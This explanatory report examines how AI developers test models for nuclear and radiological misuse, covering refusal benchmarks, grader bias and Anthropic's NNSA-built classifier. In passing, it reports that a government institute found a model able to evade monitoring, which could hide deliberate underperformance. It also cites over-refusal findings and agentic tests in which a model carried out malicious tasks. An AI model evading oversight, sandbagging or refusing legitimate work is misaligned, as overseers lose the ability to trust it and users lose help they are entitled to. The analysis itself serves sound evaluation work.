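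Severity is a good reason to test biology before chemistry, but nuclear weapons could also do enormous harm, so the case for ranking them lower depends on likelihood. Fissile material is difficult to get, and OpenAI cites no comparable barrier for biology. It sees practical laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles for a novice in biology, and a model might be able to teach some of that skill.

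Biology also has ready-made tests. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists answered about 22% of its questions correctly. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all report that their 2026 models scored between 54% and 58% on versions of this test. The test settings differ, so small gaps between the models mean little, but each company can compare its model with human experts without recruiting experts itself.

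The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions. Despite its name, it has sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but none on nuclear or radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues mention a radiochemistry topic among its questions but report scores only for biology and chemistry. A developer that relies on WMDP for its CBRN testing will therefore have no nuclear score, even if it considers nuclear risk important.

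WMDP had sensitive information removed before publication, which shows that a benchmark can deal with dangerous knowledge without printing it. This would be harder for a nuclear weapons benchmark, because its developers would need to know that their harmless questions were a good guide to the dangerous knowledge, much of which is classified. Legal controls on nuclear information also limit what a company can collect or write down for a test.

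Secrecy doesn't prevent all testing for nuclear risk, and it is an even weaker reason to leave out radiological risk. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all tested for both. Secrecy mainly limits how much a reassuring result can show, because a grader who doesn't know the classified facts may not recognise a dangerous answer.

Refusal tests depend less on secret knowledge than capability tests do. A grader can see that a model has declined to help with a weapon without knowing how the weapon works. Partial answers are harder to grade, because the grader has to judge whether the information the model provided was harmful. Even so, secrecy justifies missing capability results better than it justifies missing refusal results.

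### Governments and outside testers

A government with nuclear weapons can check a model's answers against classified information, which companies can't do. In the United States, the Department of Energy has most of the relevant expertise. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on the nuclear classifier. OpenAI says it plans to consult US national security officials about how to assess nuclear and radiological risk.

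The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a general AI testing body within the Department of Commerce, works with developers to test commercial models. It has no nuclear weapons laboratories of its own, so a classified test for nuclear misuse would probably depend on the Department of Energy.

The UK government's AI Security Institute examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI published the system card. The published results are about how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, the institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. Evading monitoring is relevant to dangerous-capability tests in general, because a model that can conceal its reasoning may also be able to conceal that it is deliberately underperforming. However, the results aren't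 evidence about nuclear knowledge or refusals, and neither is a system card's statement that a government institute tested a model.

Governments also influence testing through legislation. SB 53 made it compulsory to publish a framework, which had been voluntary. Anthropic supported the law partly because it lets developers decide how to implement their safety measures. That flexibility may help explain why a company can name nuclear risk in a compliance document without publishing a test for it.

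Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of its thresholds for severe harm and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It may also share how it tested the model and what it found. Google must first find the problem in its own tests.

Most outside testers that developers name are private organisations with expertise largely in biology. Anthropic's biological tests for Fable 5.1 involved SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI also used material from SecureBio and Dyno, and 60 questions it had written with Gryphon Scientific. Developers can return to these suppliers for each new model, which makes biological testing easier to repeat.

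Unlike biology testing, nuclear and radiological testing has no common source. OpenAI recruited individual specialists, Google used outside groups that it did not name, Amazon hired Nemesys, and Anthropic worked with a government agency. Anthropic's partnership concerned a classifier, while the other three companies examined what a model could do. None of the four results can serve as a benchmark for the others in the way the virologists' scores do for biology.

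## How is a refusal test built, run and scored?

Anthropic published four headline percentages from its refusal test when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

| Measure | Model alone | Model on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, on harmful prompts | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Over-refusal rate, on benign prompts | 0% | 0.34% |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the model receives standing instructions called a system prompt. What the four figures show about nuclear and radiological requests depends on what Anthropic forbids, which prompts it wrote, how it ran them and how it judged the answers.

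### From a policy to a set of prompts

A test needs a written policy first, because a grader can't call an answer a failure unless it breaks a rule. Anthropic tests its models against its Usage Policy. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development* bars people from using the models to develop high-yield explosives, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or the precursors of any of these.

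A test may not include prompts about everything the policy bans. The Fable 5.1 test covers 16 policy areas, as did Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The two cards name some of these areas when discussing the results, such as illegal substances, disordered eating and violent extremism. Neither gives a separate refusal result for nuclear or radiological weapons.

The best evidence that radiological weapons are among the 16 areas comes from an older card. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used 15 areas and had just added prompts about high-yield explosives to its existing ones about biological, chemical and radiological weapons. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), lists three later changes. Anthropic added illegal substances, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged two child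 safety categories. Those changes would bring the total to 16, so the radiological prompts were probably still there in September. The February list doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They may come under a broader heading, but it is less certain that the test includes them than that it includes radiological weapons.

Developers next collect prompts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a set of 6,000 handwritten ones. Some clearly broke the policy, and others were harmless questions on the same sensitive subjects. The harmless questions can reveal over-refusal only if they resemble prohibited requests closely enough that a model might refuse them. A question about how a hospital disposes of radioactive waste might qualify.

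By February 2026, recent models were getting nearly everything right on this set, so it could no longer show much difference between them. Anthropic tried a harder set of 140,000 AI-generated prompts, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign ones in each of 14 areas. The company made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the benign ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

Results on the harder harmful prompts were little different, with Opus 4.6 still giving a harmless response to 99.18% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused 8.50% of the harder benign prompts, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary benign prompts in English. It tended to treat a detailed backstory as an attempt to look legitimate, so a radiation safety officer who carefully explained their job could have been more likely to be refused than someone who just asked the question. Opus 4.6 refused only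 0.04% of the harder benign prompts.

Anthropic dropped the harder set when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, because newer models' scores had reached the ceiling on that set too. It returned to the smaller set, which its policy experts keep revising to reflect new threats and how people use the models.

Prompts with an ambiguous context have no agreed right answer to score against, so they are assessed differently. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic collected about 700 such exchanges, had an internal tool summarise the responses, and reviewed the findings by hand. One question was about the effects of exposure to a chemical agent. The previous model, Opus 4.5, treated it as an emergency medicine question and answered. Opus 4.6 refused because the details in the question together suggested that someone was choosing a target. Anthropic considered the information standard in emergency response training,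 but presented the refusal as an example of more cautious handling. Many nuclear-related requests are similarly ambiguous, so this review may cover them better than the headline percentages do.

### Choosing the languages

Anthropic runs the harmful and benign prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and combines the results. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also published each language separately:

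| Opus 4.6 | English | Arabic | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 99.11% | 99.87% | 99.78% | 99.61% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.37% | 1.09% | 1.06% | 0.35% |

By harmless response rate, the model was least safe in English and safest in Arabic among the seven languages. Arabic also had the highest over-refusal rate, so the model seems to have been more cautious in Arabic overall, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer that published only the first row would make the Arabic result look like an improvement with no downside.

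### With and without the system prompt

Anthropic tests the model alone through the API, the interface other companies use to build products on it. For the claude.ai results, it uses a near-final version of the system prompt. Production safeguards are off in both settings. For Opus 4.8, these safeguards include Anthropic's classifiers for CBRN weapons information.

Anthropic also has to decide whether to let the model "think", or write out its reasoning, before it answers. When users can turn thinking on or off, Anthropic averages the results from both modes. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1. Thinking can have a small effect on the results. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful prompts by default and to 99.74% with extended thinking.

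### How an AI model grades the answers

A team of experts could not read every answer to thousands of prompts in seven languages before a release, so Anthropic automates the grading. A second model scores each answer against a rubric, a written description of what counts as a violation. Anthropic's policy experts then read some of the transcripts to understand what kinds of mistakes the scores reflect.

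The choice of grader affects the score. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Opus 4.6 as its grader. Sonnet 4 tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale. Opus 4.6 gave more scores in the middle, so it caught moderate violations that Sonnet 4 might have passed as harmless.

Mythos Preview's results appear in cards from before and after this change. Its harmless response rate was 97.84% in April, according to *Section 8*, 97.23% in Anthropic's May card, and 95.86% in Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic was also revising its prompts during this period, and from June it counted only the answers Mythos Preview gave with thinking turned on. The grader therefore can't account for the whole drop, but the figures show how much a model's score can move when the test changes.

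Some simple arithmetic shows why a strict grader matters so much when failures are rare. Let *h* be the share of answers that really are harmless, *a* the share of harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags, and *m* the share of harmful answers that it misses. The published rate will be:

measured rate = *h* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *m*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of a model's answers are harmless, and that the grader wrongly flags 4% of those and misses 10% of the harmful ones. The measured rate of harmless answers would be 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 95.1%. The model would appear to fail almost five times as often as it does because of false alarms. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative so that it can see a wider range of possible failures. That makes sense for a developer looking for things to fix, but it makes the score a poor estimate of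 how often the model gives dangerous help.

A grader can also pass a harmful response. Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade other Claude models, and the two may have the same gaps in knowledge. If neither identifies a technical detail about radioactive material as dangerous, the tested model may include it and the grader may let it pass. Anthropic does not report, with these results, how often its grader agrees with human experts, a figure that would be especially useful for radiological prompts.

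### What the four percentages mean

With no system prompt, the grader judged 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful prompts to be harmless and 5.33% to facilitate harm, almost two percentage points worse than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to prompts about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details to try to reduce the harm to someone who might go ahead anyway. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but the grader still flagged them for the procedural detail.

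The low score is therefore weak evidence of a problem with weapons requests. The habit behind it could still matter there, because an answer that declines to help with a radiological weapon but then explains too much about the surrounding subject would fail in the same way.

On claude.ai, the score was 99.53%, as the failure rate fell to 0.47%, or about one prompt in 213. The model and its knowledge were the same, and Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the system prompt. According to an earlier card, reviewers found that Opus 4.8 sometimes explained its refusals at such length that it disclosed more than it needed to, so Anthropic strengthened the instruction to keep responses and caveats short. An instruction like that can remove the extra detail without changing the model's decision to refuse.

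This higher figure applies only to claude.ai users. A company that builds its own product through the API writes its own system prompt, which may contain no safety instructions. For that company's users, 94.67% is the more relevant starting point, although Anthropic's other safeguards may block some answers.

The model alone refused 0% of the benign prompts, which is the best possible result, but it could still refuse other harmless questions. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For example, after 3,000 benign prompts with no refusals, the true refusal rate could be up to about 0.1%.

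On claude.ai, the model refused 0.34% of benign prompts. The instructions that made it safer also made it refuse benign prompts slightly more often. The same happened with the other three models for which Anthropic reports both settings. Sonnet 5 had the largest increase, from 0.59% to 1.54%.

Anthropic found that over-refusal rose between the previous Sonnet model and Sonnet 5, most of all in the explosives area, where Sonnet 5 was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation. These refusals are the most relevant to nuclear work because people who work with radioactive material also have to ask about those subjects.

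### What an average can hide

All four figures combine 16 policy areas, so a large change in one area barely moves the overall rate. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the harmless response rate for illegal substances without a system prompt rose by about ten percentage points. Anthropic reports that the overall rate rose by only 0.55 points, from 97.43% to 97.98%.

The overall scores can't rule out a serious weakness in one area, such as radiological weapons. By the same arithmetic, if the 16 areas carry equal weight and radiological weapons are one of them, Fable 5.1 could have failed on 7.5% of the radiological prompts and still scored 99.53% on claude.ai, provided it made no mistakes elsewhere. For the model without a system prompt, the figure is 85%. Nothing suggests that either happened, and Anthropic's account of the illegal substances results makes the 85% failure rate very unlikely.

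Anthropic gives margins of error of ±0.73 points for the model alone and ±0.08 on claude.ai. These don't solve this problem, because they describe how much the overall rate might vary by chance, not how the failures are spread across the areas.

### Conversations with simulated users

The figures so far come from single-turn tests, in which the model receives one message and gives one answer. A person with bad intentions might start with harmless questions and reveal their purpose gradually. Multi-turn tests cover this case, but developers need someone to play the user because each message depends on the model's last answer.

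Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for each test case, describing the user's persona, objectives and tactics. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages, and the model under test replies. In February, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 98 test cases in ten risk areas, including one called "deadly weapons". It ran each case ten times, randomly varying features such as tone and situation, for a total of 980 conversations.

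The score is the appropriate response rate, the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A model with a 99% chance of responding well to each message, independently of the others, would therefore score only about 90% on ten-message conversations. In child safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful prompts but behaved appropriately in only 84% of the longer conversations. The two tests use different prompts, so conversation length may not be the only reason for the gap. On claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately in all of the longer conversations.

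Among the weapons areas, Anthropic mentions a decline for biological weapons, where Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled conversations worse than Mythos 5. The claude.ai instructions helped close the gap. Across the policy areas, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. They also found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, a mistake that a single-turn test can't detect.

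A refusal test's scores also depend on the model that simulates the user. When Anthropic switched that model from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 in May, the simulated users became more persuasive and technically detailed. The company changed the multi-turn grader and adjusted a few of the rubrics at the same time. The tested model could therefore score lower than before without behaving any differently.

The rules for partial help can also change. In a new set of conversations about influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. Each risk area has its own rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. If a model scored 90% for biological weapons and 85% in another area, that would not mean it was safer on biological weapons.

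### OpenAI's hard cases

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, because those models did so well on its older tests that the results were not informative.

OpenAI's main score is the safe completion rate, so a partial answer can pass if it leaves out the harmful part. OpenAI also measures how often a model refuses legitimate requests. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, so the greater safety did not come from refusing harmless requests more often.

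OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so a score of 90% would not mean that the model gave unsafe answers to a tenth of ordinary harmful requests. Choosing cases this way also favors new models over old ones. If a developer selects conversations that its earlier models handled badly, those models will score poorly, and a new model with different weaknesses may look better than it would on a fresh set. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It expected its earlier models to score low on that test because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

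Test prompts taken from real conversations are close to what people actually ask, which is hard to achieve with handwritten prompts. But serious attempts to get help with a nuclear or radiological weapon are presumably a tiny fraction of the traffic, so developers can't draw many test cases from it. They can write prompts by hand to fill that gap.

Anthropic now uses real traffic in some areas too. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes an election test for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests based on patterns in real use. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300.

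### xAI's two very different results

xAI's main refusal test for Grok 4.20 is simpler. It consists of several thousand single-turn requests that break the company's policy, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A separate model judges whether Grok assisted or refused. The result is a violation rate, the share of requests with which the model assisted, and xAI reports it as 0.00.

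xAI rounds its rates to two decimal places, so a reported 0.00 could be any rate below 0.5%. In a set of 4,000 prompts, that would allow up to 19 violations. Fable 5.1's failure rate on claude.ai, 0.47%, would also appear as 0.00 if Anthropic rounded it the same way.

The card reports no over-refusal rate to compare with this result. xAI says it trains the model to avoid refusing sensitive or controversial questions, but readers can't check from the card whether that worked.

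xAI got a much worse result from AgentHarm, a public test in which a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. The tasks are explicitly malicious, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Grok 4.20's violation rate was 0.30, so it went along with roughly three in ten of them, even though xAI had made no attempt to disguise the requests. xAI describes this as refusing most requests and says it will explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring.

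Anthropic's models also refuse less reliably as agents. In a closed test environment, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of 112 harmful computer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, refused 79.5%. A high refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent. The tasks involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and Anthropic does not list weapons among them, so these tests provide no direct evidence about how an agent would treat a nuclear or radiological task.

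### Why the scores do not make a ranking

Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 and Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts when tested without a system prompt, but the tests differ too much to show that Grok 4.20 refuses more reliably.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | xAI, Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the main prompts | Set curated by policy experts | Difficult cases from real use | Internal set of policy violations |
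| What counts as success | The answer does not facilitate the harm | The response and actions comply with policy | The model refuses |
| Over-refusal | 0% alone, 0.34% on claude.ai | Lower than for earlier models | Not reported |
| Main result | 94.67% alone, 99.53% on claude.ai | Equal to or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Violation rate of 0.00 |

Each company tests against its own policy. The prompts also differ in difficulty, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. xAI's grader classifies each answer as assistance or refusal, while Anthropic's may flag an answer that refuses the request but adds too much practical detail. Both companies' scores might therefore change if they swapped graders, even if their models stayed the same.

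Such effects can be large. In July, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model, a drop of more than two-thirds in the failure rate. Anthropic attributed the change to routine updates to its evaluations. This gap is larger than many of the differences between models in the same table.

Comparisons within one table are more reliable because the developer has usually rerun the older models on the current test. OpenAI does this for Astra and warns that scores from its previous system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. A fair ranking of different companies' models would need the same prompts, grader and settings for all of them. Outside researchers have made such comparisons for over-refusal.

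## How was Anthropic's nuclear classifier tested with the US government?

Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. In a test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic published this result separately from its refusal scores, which cover too many subjects to show much about nuclear requests.

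The classifier labels conversations so that Anthropic can look for misuse. Nothing in the company's description suggests that it decides whether Claude answers, so this was not a refusal test. But the work is the best-documented case of a government nuclear agency helping a developer test a protection.

### Red-teaming in a top secret environment

The partnership began in April 2024 with a test of the model itself. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

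The secure setting matters because NNSA's experts know things that Anthropic's staff are not allowed to know. In a top secret environment, testers could presumably ask questions that contained classified information and write down which parts of an answer were correct, which they could not do elsewhere.

Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said the aim was to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public does not know how many people took part, what they asked, or whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer.

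Anthropic's decision to build a classifier doesn't reveal the findings either. Anthropic might have built it because the testers found something alarming, or because it expected later models to be more dangerous. It gave only the general reason that it wanted to monitor for the risk as well as assess it.

### Building a test without sharing secrets

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on protections. Each had information that it could not give the other: NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic says that this was harder to deal with than the technical work. The solution had five steps:

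1. NNSA used what it had learned from the red-teaming to put together a list of risk indicators. These are signs that separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts. Each had an expected label, either harmful or benign.
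4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's feedback, and the two repeated the cycle.

Because people with access to classified knowledge looked at the results, NNSA's check avoids the problem of one Claude model grading another.

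The check was not fully independent, because NNSA also supplied the indicators and the example prompts. The test therefore shows how well Anthropic turned the agency's list of indicators into a working classifier, but not whether the list was complete. If NNSA left out an indicator, perhaps because it was too sensitive to share, that indicator could be missing from both the classifier and the test.

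Repeating the cycle could also have inflated the results. If Anthropic adjusted the classifier until it did well on a set of prompts and then reported its score on those prompts, that score would probably be higher than its score on new ones. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and does not say whether the last round used new prompts.

The classifier also has a narrow focus. Anthropic describes the indicators as signs of nuclear weapons development and reports the detection rate for "nuclear weapons queries". It gives no result for dirty bombs, sabotage of nuclear facilities or theft of material, where the case for worrying about AI models is strongest.

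### What the three percentages mean

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and published three results from the synthetic test:

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 94.8% | Concerning prompts that the classifier flagged |
| False positives | 0 | Benign prompts that the classifier flagged |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | All prompts that the classifier labelled correctly |

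The classifier wrongly labelled the remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts, about one in 19, as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first reported these as benign conversations labelled harmful, which would have been a problem for students and engineers, but later published a correction.

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages are enough to estimate the mix. (The calculations from here on are not Anthropic's.) Since there were no false positives, every error was a miss. The classifier got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, and it got 5.2% of the concerning prompts wrong. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

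*p* × 5.2% = 3.8%

*p* = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Because Anthropic rounded the percentages, the true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

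The accuracy figure, which many reports headlined as 96%, is the least useful of the three, partly because of this mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on the same test. With equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, Anthropic's classifier would have scored 97.4% without being any better.

### What zero false positives can prove

A test with only about 80 benign prompts could easily miss a small problem. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of all benign conversations like the ones in the test. The chance that it makes no mistakes on 80 of them is:

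(1 − *f*)⁸⁰

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations (*f* = 1%) would have about a 45% chance of getting a perfect score on this test.

The chance falls to 5% when *f* reaches about 3.7%, close to the estimate from the 3/*n* rule of thumb. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with an underlying false positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. The rate could be much lower than 3.7%, but the test was too small to rule out a rate that high.

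The detection rate is less uncertain because it is based on more prompts: about 220 concerning ones, which give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%.

Both calculations assume the test prompts were a random sample of the conversations the classifier will screen, but they were not. Anthropic says its synthetic data provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, but real traffic was "more complex and surprising". The error rates on real conversations could therefore fall outside these ranges.

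### Why small error rates matter when misuse is rare

Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. Nearly all nuclear conversations in real use are presumably innocent, so a flag there would be much more likely to be a false alarm than a flag in the test.

Suppose that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and that 100 of them are concerning. Both numbers are invented. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 and miss five. The number of false alarms would depend on the false positive rate:

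| True false positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |

All four rows are compatible with Anthropic's result. In the first row, every flagged conversation deserves attention, while in the last, a reviewer would have to read about 40 to find one that was concerning.

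The general formula, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is now the share of real conversations that are concerning, is:

share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is very small, the share of flags that are wrong depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. In the table, one conversation in 1,000 is concerning, so even a false positive rate of one in 1,000 makes about half of the flags wrong. To rule out a higher rate, a test would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags, nearly 40 times as many prompts as the synthetic test seems to have had.

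Anthropic said the results suggested that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The figures are encouraging, but 80 prompts spread over all three subjects are too few to support such a broad claim. Anthropic is right that precision matters because nuclear conversations are rare and the stakes are high, but for the same reason, a small test is a weak basis for judging it.

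The harm from a false flag depends on how the classifier is used. If it only monitors conversations, a false flag takes up a reviewer's time and exposes a harmless conversation to extra scrutiny, but the user still gets an answer. If it were used to block answers, almost 3,700 people in the last row of the table would be refused help with something legitimate.

### False flags during a news event

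By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other protections. The classifier soon flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, an error that had not occurred in the synthetic test.

These mistakes were related, because many people were asking about the same subject at once and what they wrote evidently resembled the warning signs closely enough to trigger the classifier. An average false positive rate would hide this pattern, since the rate could be very low in a quiet month and then jump during a crisis. A test set written before the crisis might contain no similar messages.

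Anthropic resolved the false flags with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single exchange about a country's nuclear weapons may look suspicious, but it is much easier to recognise as a discussion of current affairs when it is reviewed alongside many others about the same events. Anthropic reports that the extra context led to the correct label.

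When most flags are wrong, a second step can greatly raise the share that are correct. Suppose that, in the table's row with a 1% false positive rate, the second step clears 90% of the false flags but also wrongly clears 5% of the correct ones. These percentages are invented too. About 100 false flags and 90 correct ones would remain, so the share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 47%. Five more conversations would be missed, bringing the total to ten out of 100.

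Anthropic has not published error rates for its second step, so it is unclear how well that step works outside this example. Grouping conversations could also cause errors if it put a harmful one among harmless ones about the same news. Still, the episode supports Anthropic's view that several tools together can judge a conversation better than a single tool can.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were carrying out routine tests and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration because the testers could not have shaped their prompts around the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. The testers were also employees, so the example doesn't show that the classifier has ever caught a real attempt at misuse.

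The classifier monitors only a portion of conversations, which limits what it can catch, and Anthropic has not said how large that portion is. If it monitored a random 10%, for example, it would flag only about 9.5% of concerning conversations, even with a detection rate of 94.8%. Someone who had 20 concerning conversations, however, would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each conversation had the same independent chance of being caught.

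The published figures also don't show how Claude responded. It may have refused requests that the classifier missed, or answered requests that the classifier flagged, so readers can't work out from the detection rate how often Claude gives dangerous nuclear help.

### Could other developers use it?

Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and that it hoped any developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for working with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether any have done so.

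The method is probably easier to copy than the results. Another developer could follow the same five steps, but it would need NNSA's indicators and the agency's help checking the labels. It would also have to test the classifier on its own traffic, since its users may ask different questions. Anthropic's experience with the news from the Middle East suggests that testing on real traffic could produce unexpected results.

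### The dispute with the government in 2026

The project depended on good relations between Anthropic and the US government. In November 2024, Axios noted that it was unclear whether such safety testing partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did at first, and NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier under the Trump administration. When Anthropic later announced a multi-year scientific research partnership with the Department of Energy, it listed the classifier among their past projects. The new partnership aimed, in part, to help scientists do advanced research on nuclear technology, the kind of legitimate work that a nuclear classifier must avoid flagging.

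PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the administration ordered all US agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using the company's technology. The order followed a dispute over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose.

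An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), for *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. The statement did not mention the classifier. President Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the technology.

The order did not necessarily end the monitoring. Anthropic already has the indicators and runs the classifier on its own service, so it could keep running the classifier without the government's help. Improving it would be harder if NNSA stopped working with Anthropic, which would lose its source of new indicators and the experts who had checked its labels. Over time, the classifier could become less suited to what newer models can do and how people use them.

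According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House later led a thaw in relations, but a new clash followed in June, during which Anthropic's models went offline. How these events affected the work with NNSA is not public.

Anthropic had CBRN classifiers on its products in May 2026, but its card for Claude Opus 4.8 does not make clear whether they included the one it built with NNSA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was hiring analysts in July to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

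Anthropic's system cards have given nuclear risk less space over time. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a section of less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks. The September card for Fable 5.1 has no such section, though it lists real-time classifiers among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons. The missing section doesn't prove that the work with NNSA stopped, because Anthropic had by then dropped nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The August 2025 figures are still the most detailed public results for the classifier, and they come from testing an early version on a few hundred synthetic prompts.

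## How do tests weigh refusing too much against refusing too little?

Developers who train a model to refuse, or build a classifier to screen its users' requests, must decide how suspicious a request has to look before the system declines it. A stricter threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

Suppose a classifier gives every nuclear request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the developer blocks everything above a cut-off. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

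| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70% | 1% |
| 50 | 90% | 8% |
| 20 | 99% | 40% |

All three rows describe the same classifier with different thresholds for blocking a request. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a developer needs a classifier that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones more clearly. Such a classifier might block 97% of the harmful requests and only 3% of the legitimate ones. If a developer reports fewer wrongful refusals but not how many harmful requests it now misses, readers can't tell whether it improved the classifier or only moved the threshold.

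### Who bears the cost of nuclear refusals

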